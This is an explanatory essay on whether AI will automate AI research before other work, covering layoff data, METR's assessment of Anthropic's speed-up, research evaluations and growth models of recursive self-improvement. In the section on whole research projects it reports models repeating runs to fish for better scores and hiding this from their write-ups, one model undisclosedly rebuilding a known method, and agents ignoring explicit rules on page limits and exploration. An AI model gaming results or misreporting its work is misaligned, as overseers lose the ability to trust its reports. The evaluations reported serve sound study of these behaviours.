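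Replying to some of the critics, Barnett agreed that AI would eventually match or surpass people at practically everything, but did not see how this counted against the essay's thesis. He also denied that the thesis belittled technological progress. He argued that progress depends on general infrastructure, tools and supporting labor as well as research, so someone can value new medicines highly and still think that automating research alone is not the best way to get them. He restated the thesis more precisely as the claim that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labor across the economy.

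The restated thesis is plausible, but it concerns how much value each kind of automation creates and doesn't settle which comes first. AI research could accelerate in 2028 and still account for a small share of the value AI creates over the following 20 years. To support their claim about which comes first, Erdil and Barnett need two further arguments: that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs, and that research soon stalls without more computing power.

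Labs may be able to pursue both kinds of automation at once. Erdil and Barnett advised them to build agents for ordinary office and computer work, arguing that these would earn more than AI built to assist elite scientists. But software companies pay for coding agents, and labs use the same agents in their own research, so a lab that aims only for revenue still automates part of AI research.

### Jobs and research in late 2026

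Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully automate research, and that science would accelerate greatly only afterwards. By December 2026, AI had not fully automated research, so the prediction could still come true. But AI had not automated jobs on the scale they described, and it was already speeding up some kinds of research.

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out jobs lost when companies froze hiring or did not replace people who left. It may also include cuts that had other causes, since companies choose which reason to give. In June, Goldman used its model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

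The monthly number of announced job cuts attributed to AI varies widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports 20,992 in November, or 28% of all announced cuts. The total for the first eleven months was 142,393, up 160% from a year earlier. Many of the companies that cited AI in November made consumer goods or sold insurance, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Erdil and Barnett would expect this spread beyond the technology industry.

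These are still small numbers for the US labor market. The eleven-month total averages about 13,000 cuts a month, whereas *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone. Even that was only 1% of payrolls. In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record.

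The unemployment rate is an imperfect measure of displacement because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the rate fell to 4.0% that month because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

Signs of harm are clearer in particular groups. Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. These effects fit the early stage of an automation wave, but they are far from the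 reshaping of labor markets that Erdil and Barnett described.

AI's largest effect on employment so far may be in construction. Goldman estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centers have risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the general trend in construction. These jobs reflect the heavy investment in computing power that Erdil and Barnett expected, but AI has not automated them.

A wave of job losses could still come. Goldman expects displacement to have a larger effect after 2027 and thinks a recession could trigger it. Routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator disappeared mainly in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return. Slow adoption may also hide what AI can already do, since only a quarter of US workplaces used AI at the time of Goldman's report.

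AI has achieved much more in mathematics than in most office jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI was also writing most of Anthropic's code, and METR's study suggested that AI had sped up the company's progress.

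These results count against Erdil and Barnett's timetable. They had predicted a large acceleration in science only after AI had mastered "the messy and complex demands of real-world work", but mathematics sped up while unemployment was at 4%. The results count less against their reasons for the prediction. Mathematics and coding are the kinds of abstract reasoning that they had called easiest to automate, and they argued that most research requires much more than that. AI research lies somewhere between pure mathematics and laboratory science, since researchers can do it on computers but have to run experiments.

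Some people who expect an explosion also agree that today's AI cannot replace most workers. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel believes improvements in AI research will come first and supply the missing abilities. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that labs will fully automate AI research in 2027. If that happened while unemployment was still near 4%, Erdil and Barnett would have been wrong about whether AI research or the wider economy is automated first.

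## Can AI do the whole job of an AI researcher?

AI cannot yet do the whole job of an AI researcher. In tests during 2026, AI agents handled the engineering in research projects on their own but did not match good human researchers on the research itself. But partial automation seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, sooner than many forecasters expected.

Erdil and Barnett think research takes much more than coding and reasoning. If they are right, automating AI research is about as hard as automating remote work in general, and Erdil's long timeline for remote work also applies to AI research.

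### What a research job consists of

Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from O\*NET, a US survey that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. In their essay for Epoch AI, they went through its 14 tasks for medical scientists and guessed which ones need only abstract reasoning, which they took to include coding and writing reports. They picked six, including only one of the five most important tasks. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. It classified much of the work as needing more than reasoning.

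Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, though. They handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and operate electron microscopes, while AI researchers do almost all their work on computers. Without the laboratory tasks, the argument rests on skills that AI researchers also need, such as planning long projects, working with a team and keeping track of a great deal of information. Planning and directing studies, for example, is one of the eight tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought required more than reasoning.

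O\*NET also has a task list for computer scientists, but it is too vague to settle the matter. Its first task is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), Denain, Ho and their colleague Joe Kwon therefore drew up their own list of more than 60 tasks at leading AI companies. The list follows the research cycle through six categories. The category for running systems, for example, includes catching problems in training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the public service stable. They rated each task on a six-point scale for how far current AI automated it.

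| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
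| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

For an intelligence explosion, the step from level 4 to level 5 may matter most. At level 4 a person still has to approve the output, so human attention limits how much work gets done. Denain and colleagues call their ratings quite subjective, and they do not know which tasks AI would have to take over before an explosion could begin. AIs doing research might never need to write memos for each other. They might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of tasks based on human work would miss.

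Task lists can also make a job look closer to automation than it is, because new obstacles appear once AI has removed the old ones. Epoch AI's February essay about one staff member's job gives the example that if AI learned to prepare better podcast interview questions than the staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions. The writer also asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent copied the main text to the first site but made up the footnotes.

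In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result fits the skeptics' view that research and other remote work are similarly hard to automate, but only weakly supports it, because AI that was one year away from automating research and ten years away from automating other remote work would also fail today.

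### Tests on whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch's October 2026 test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

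On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. A lab that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would take some of the time the agents saved.

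Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. This suggests that the models have trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

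This is one task, and the comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a human project that had already succeeded, while many human projects fail. Labs can also spend far more on their agents than the thousands of dollars Epoch spent. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a similar result in July with a different method. Most tests leave out open-ended research because they use narrow tasks that a computer can grade. Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences, but the reviewers there are overworked and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, and asked the paper's authors to grade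 the answer. They call this a "shadow evaluation".

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. According to the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask an AI tool for reviews and how long the paper could be. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. But bad judgment does not explain why the agents broke the page limit. That looks more like the trouble with long, loosely supervised work that Erdil and Barnett had predicted.

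### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the judgment behind good research, such as knowing which problem to work on and which experiment to run next. Taste matters a lot when chips are scarce, because a researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments.

AI now does very well at one part of the job, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them when the problem is already fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this with eight AI research tasks. A separate coding agent does the programming, so the score doesn't depend on programming skill. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits. With a budget of 40 GPU-hours, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts, meaning it needed less than half the compute for a comparable result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15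 to 4.37, so the lead could be small.

Across 20 models, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. But the tasks are much easier than research at a leading lab. Each runs on a single chip and has results that are easy to check. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the models' gains so far have come from shallow and moderate optimization, not from new ideas.

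AI looks weaker at choosing problems, which TasteVal does not test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language technology and had them propose small follow-up experiments. Of 415 proposals, AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those as also non-obvious and going beyond the original paper. But when the models ranked their own proposals, there was no clear evidence that their top choice was the best one more often than the first one they had written.

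A lab with enough chips can partly make up for poor choices by running more experiments. If chips are the limit, poor choices do more harm, and people who choose well remain valuable even when AI does everything else.

### How much of the work AI already does

Labs can benefit from AI that does only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality.

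OpenAI's research organization recorded 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As recently as June 2026, agents were working less time than people. The top tenth of researchers by AI usage each used more than $7,000 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI acknowledged that such figures measure adoption, not research progress. An agent's working day may also achieve much less than a person's, or consist of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

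OpenAI has also said that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose the settings and chips for the final stage of training a smaller model, Luna, and ran that stage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. An OpenAI employee later qualified how much of this Sol had devised itself. Running an established procedure is useful, but it is a different skill from inventing a better one, and Sol fell short at inventing one in Epoch's test.

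Anthropic has published a chart of the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trends and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, and the podcast example above shows why that could be wrong.

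### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what all this AI labor achieves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

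METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. On its main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

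The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It also matters which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the scores of unreleased models are included.

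METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Other causes are harder to exclude. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were a new kind of model rather than a result of AI doing the research. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% applies only to the current acceleration.

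Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

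### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

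Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check METR's reasons for finding no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

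The public can see much of the evidence that Anthropic sped up, but very little of the evidence about why it did or whether the speed-up will continue, which are the questions that matter most for an intelligence explosion. METR's judgment still deserves some weight, because it saw the non-public data and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. But METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

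### What a twofold speed-up implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, Cotra explains, because AI progress comes from more training compute as well as better software. If each normally contributes half of a year's progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

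Software progress itself needs both labor and experimental compute. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, and uses a standard formula in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, is exactly 1:

rate of software progress ∝ √(labor × experimental compute)

With compute growing as before, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive. That is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passes, which is worth more than ten colleagues, because colleagues would have to coordinate.

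Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and past research in which people misjudged how much AI helped them.

Skeptics can argue from Cotra's numbers that if ten times the labor only doubled progress, scarce compute and harder ideas absorbed most of the benefit, as Erdil and Barnett's argument implies. Even if AI did its share instantly, a tenfold gain would leave people about a tenth of the original work. Further large gains would require automating that tenth, which the tests suggest includes choosing problems and judging results.

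A lasting doubling of the pace would make later advances arrive sooner, but it would not be a runaway acceleration. Anthropic's supply of chips also kept growing throughout the period METR studied. The speed-up is far below the tenfold one in Erdil's 2025 definition. Cotra estimates that software is improving two to three times as fast as before.

Stronger evidence would be a series of measurements in which each gain in capability produced a larger speed-up than the last. METR's assessment provides only one good measurement, at one company.

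### The AI Futures Project's update

One measurement led Kokotajlo's group to change its forecasts substantially. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

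They calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This roughly follows from METR's numbers, since 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 is a rise to about 1.7. At that speed, the real world is about five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimate the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
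| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation chart | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Nearly all use data from Anthropic, either METR's estimate or the company's own figures, so an error in that data would shift several dates at once. Davidson's model assumes an explosion, so it can't help decide whether one will happen. Most of the others extrapolate a recent trend to the point where AI can do the entire job, but agents failed at whole projects in Epoch's test and the shadow evaluations.

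On the other hand, those tests used models older than the best ones Anthropic had internally by October, and TasteVal suggests that a few months can make a large difference. Lifland and colleagues also found reasons for somewhat later dates. When they assumed that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, their full model predicted slower growth afterwards than when they used the November figure alone.

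The full model had also failed to predict the speed-up it was now being used to extrapolate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be progressing at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Their surprise is a good reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner than they had thought, but it also makes a date as precise as February 2027 hard to trust.

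## Would AI research keep accelerating if ideas were the only limit?

AI research could keep accelerating, but the evidence does not show whether it would. If AI did all the research and the only obstacle was that new ideas get harder to find, progress would accelerate as long as r, the returns to research effort, was above 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and modest changes in the assumptions move them from one side to the other.

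Work from 2026 adds two complications. The feedback loop probably wasn't strong enough to sustain itself with the AI of mid-2026. Each cycle of the loop also takes time, which limits how fast growth can get.

### Where the condition comes from

Let A stand for software efficiency and E for research effort. A model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for innovation in general gives

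growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more a larger research effort achieves at any one time. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a research team of fixed size improves software at half the old rate once efficiency has doubled.

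Progress by a team of fixed size therefore slows. Cunningham and colleagues note the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

AI could change this, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E then rises in proportion to A, and putting A in place of E gives

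growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates.

The same equation lets researchers estimate r from history, before AI has automated anything. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while human research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. This means λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

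### Two worked cases

This example assumes β = 1 and a first doubling of A that takes six months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). At r = 1.2, each doubling therefore takes about 13% less time than the last (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87), and the doubling times add up to a finite total of 6 ÷ (1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 46 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the total grows without limit.

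| Efficiency gain | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32-fold | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| About a million-fold | 43 months | 120 months | 605 months |
| Unlimited | 46 months | Never | Never |

The cases start out much alike, though they end very differently. The second doubling takes 5.2 months at r = 1.2 and 6.9 months at r = 0.8. Measurements of AI progress are so noisy that an observer could easily miss the difference.

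An r above 1 also doesn't guarantee a quick explosion. How much research speeds up when AI first takes over can matter as much as r. If efficiency normally triples each year, it doubles about every 7.6 months, so a first doubling that takes six months is only a little faster than usual. From that start, with r = 1.2, progress would take about 41 months to reach ten times the normal pace, the threshold in Erdil's 2025 definition. If the first doubling took one month instead, it would take about two months.

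The threshold depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the speeds also depend on their individual values. With λ = 1 instead of β = 1, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling 11% shorter than the last, and the doublings take 55 months in total.

All these figures ignore the need for computing power to run experiments, as well as the physical limits on how efficient software can be.

### What past software suggests about r

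In the 2024 paper *Estimating idea production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and their Epoch colleague Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. They found an r of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. Their estimates fell on both sides of 1, and the paper included none for large language models.

It isn't clear which kind of software is the best guide to language models, so Erdil and Barnett's even odds for research that needs only effort are a reasonable estimate.

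Davidson, of Forethought, started from the same 1.4 and adjusted it for the differences between that record and an automated lab:

- Better training makes a model more capable as well as cheaper to train. Small machine learning experiments suggested that one doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies a lab could run, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson used 2, which raised r to 2.8.
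- Improvements made after the initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raised it to about 4.
- Experimental compute would stop growing, which lowered it to about 3.
- Past researchers could also keep inventing algorithms for ever-larger computers, where nobody had yet looked. On fixed chips that source of easy ideas would dry up, so Davidson lowered the estimate further.

Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1, so the historical estimate is fairly weak evidence about an automated lab until someone can measure them.

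### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt put the probability that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%. He meant a singularity that would push effective compute more than 500 times above its trend, or about five years' worth of algorithmic progress. The probability that one actually happens could be lower, for instance if governments or labs prevented it.

Greenblatt estimated that algorithmic efficiency had been growing about 3.5-fold a year, while computing hardware grew fourfold and the research workforce, adjusted for quality, doubled. Because people get in each other's way, he counted the doubled workforce as only 1.6 times as much labor. He guessed that researchers would work 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 in research and labor a weight of 0.6.

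Greenblatt first concluded from these numbers that doubling AI labor would multiply the rate of software progress by about 2.3, more than the factor of 2 that acceleration requires. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that the calculation was wrong because its result depended on using a year as the unit of time, and Greenblatt agreed.

The corrected method compares growth rates. Research inputs had grown at the weighted average of the rates for compute and labor:

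0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.84

Efficiency had grown 3.5-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25, so r was about 1.5. Only labor grows in a software explosion, so multiplying r by labor's weight of 0.6 gives 0.9, just short of the threshold. If efficiency had grown fourfold a year, the result would be 0.99.

Greenblatt originally assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency was worth about one doubling of labor. After reading Davidson's argument, he thought two doublings more likely. That change alone would raise the 0.9 to about 1.8. The conclusion thus depends mostly on how much additional useful research a more capable model does, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

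Greenblatt's calculation already allows for a fixed supply of compute, whereas Erdil and Barnett's even odds do not.

### A model for partly automated research

The simple equation describes a lab in which AI does everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which nine economists first released in July 2026, also covers labs in which people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three steps and multiply their strengths, which they measure as elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if

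r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

In the simple model, the product of the last two terms is exactly 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. In a real lab, the product could be well below 1, because better AI doesn't help with the parts of research that only people can do.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute. The third term comes from the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found almost no direct evidence for the middle term, which would have to reach 15% per index point.

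Their estimate of 9% per point comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

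This could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the latest points are worth more than the early ones.

The value of r is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold gain each year for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a 1.5-fold gain for small models and a 2.5-fold gain for the largest. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold gain for the whole training process, and Ho (2026) estimated a tenfold gain. If research inputs triple each year and the 9% is right, these rates imply feedback loops of very different strengths.

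| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied r | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Ho | 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The bottom row shows that the verdict "not yet self-sustaining" depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress one trusts. It does not show that an explosion has begun, because it combines numbers from different periods and methods.

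The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may also have grown faster than the model assumes. If such agents had averaged a tenth of research spending over that period, total inputs would have grown so fast that r would be below 0.6, unless algorithms had also started to improve faster. Labs do not publish the spending shares needed to check this.

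### Spurts that run out

Even a loop with a strength above 1 could stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training has two parts and AI can improve only one. If each part accounts for half the cost, making one free would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until people improved the other part. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

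A test with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible, suggests that today's AI agents run out of ideas. Human contributors' time cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress roughly leveled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

Cunningham and a co-author, Manish Shetty, compare this to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach, and further spending on the same agents then brings little. A better model can reach a higher branch. If this is right, a lab gains much less from running a million copies of a model than you would expect from the number of copies, and each burst of progress has to produce the better model that makes the next burst possible. Phil Trammell, another of the nine economists, argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that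 limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

None of this adds up to a strong case that the loop will fizzle out. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, both of METR, wrote in a note for the organization that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

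### Naam's claim that the loop is 5–10 times too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Naam argues that on the best current data the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

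Naam takes the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but that paper's own numbers imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15% divided by 9%). The most likely source of the difference is the middle term.

Besides the staff survey, the paper offers another way to estimate that term. It multiplies the value of a capability gain, relative to running more copies, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. An Epoch study from 2023 implies that one index point is equivalent to running about 15–30% more copies. If running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point adds 1.5–3% to research effort. The threshold is 15%, so by this estimate the loop is 5–10 times too weak, which matches Naam's range.

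The match doesn't prove that Naam calculated it this way, but the claim requires AI to have raised total research effort by only 30–60% over the 16 index points between the two Claude models. That is possible, because the engineers' fourfold figure was probably too high and covered only their own work, which is one input to research. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only twofold, and the loop would need to be about 3.5 times stronger.

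The calculation is good evidence that no explosion is under way, but it is much less informative about fully automated research, which is what Naam set out to judge. The spending share is low because people still do much of the work, and automation would raise it. If AI researchers were the only input, the share would be 100%, and each index point would add 15–30% to research effort. The loop would then be between one and two times as strong as an explosion requires. For Naam's figure to hold in that case, r would have to be between 0.05 and 0.2, far below the published estimates.

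Noah Smith, an economics writer who published Naam's essay in his newsletter, wrote in his introduction that he was agnostic and that the case rested on many assumptions. In November, his *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) set out the arguments on both sides. One of Naam's arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. The nearest thing to a reply is METR's finding, published that month, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This weakens Naam's argument considerably but doesn't address the estimate of 5–10.

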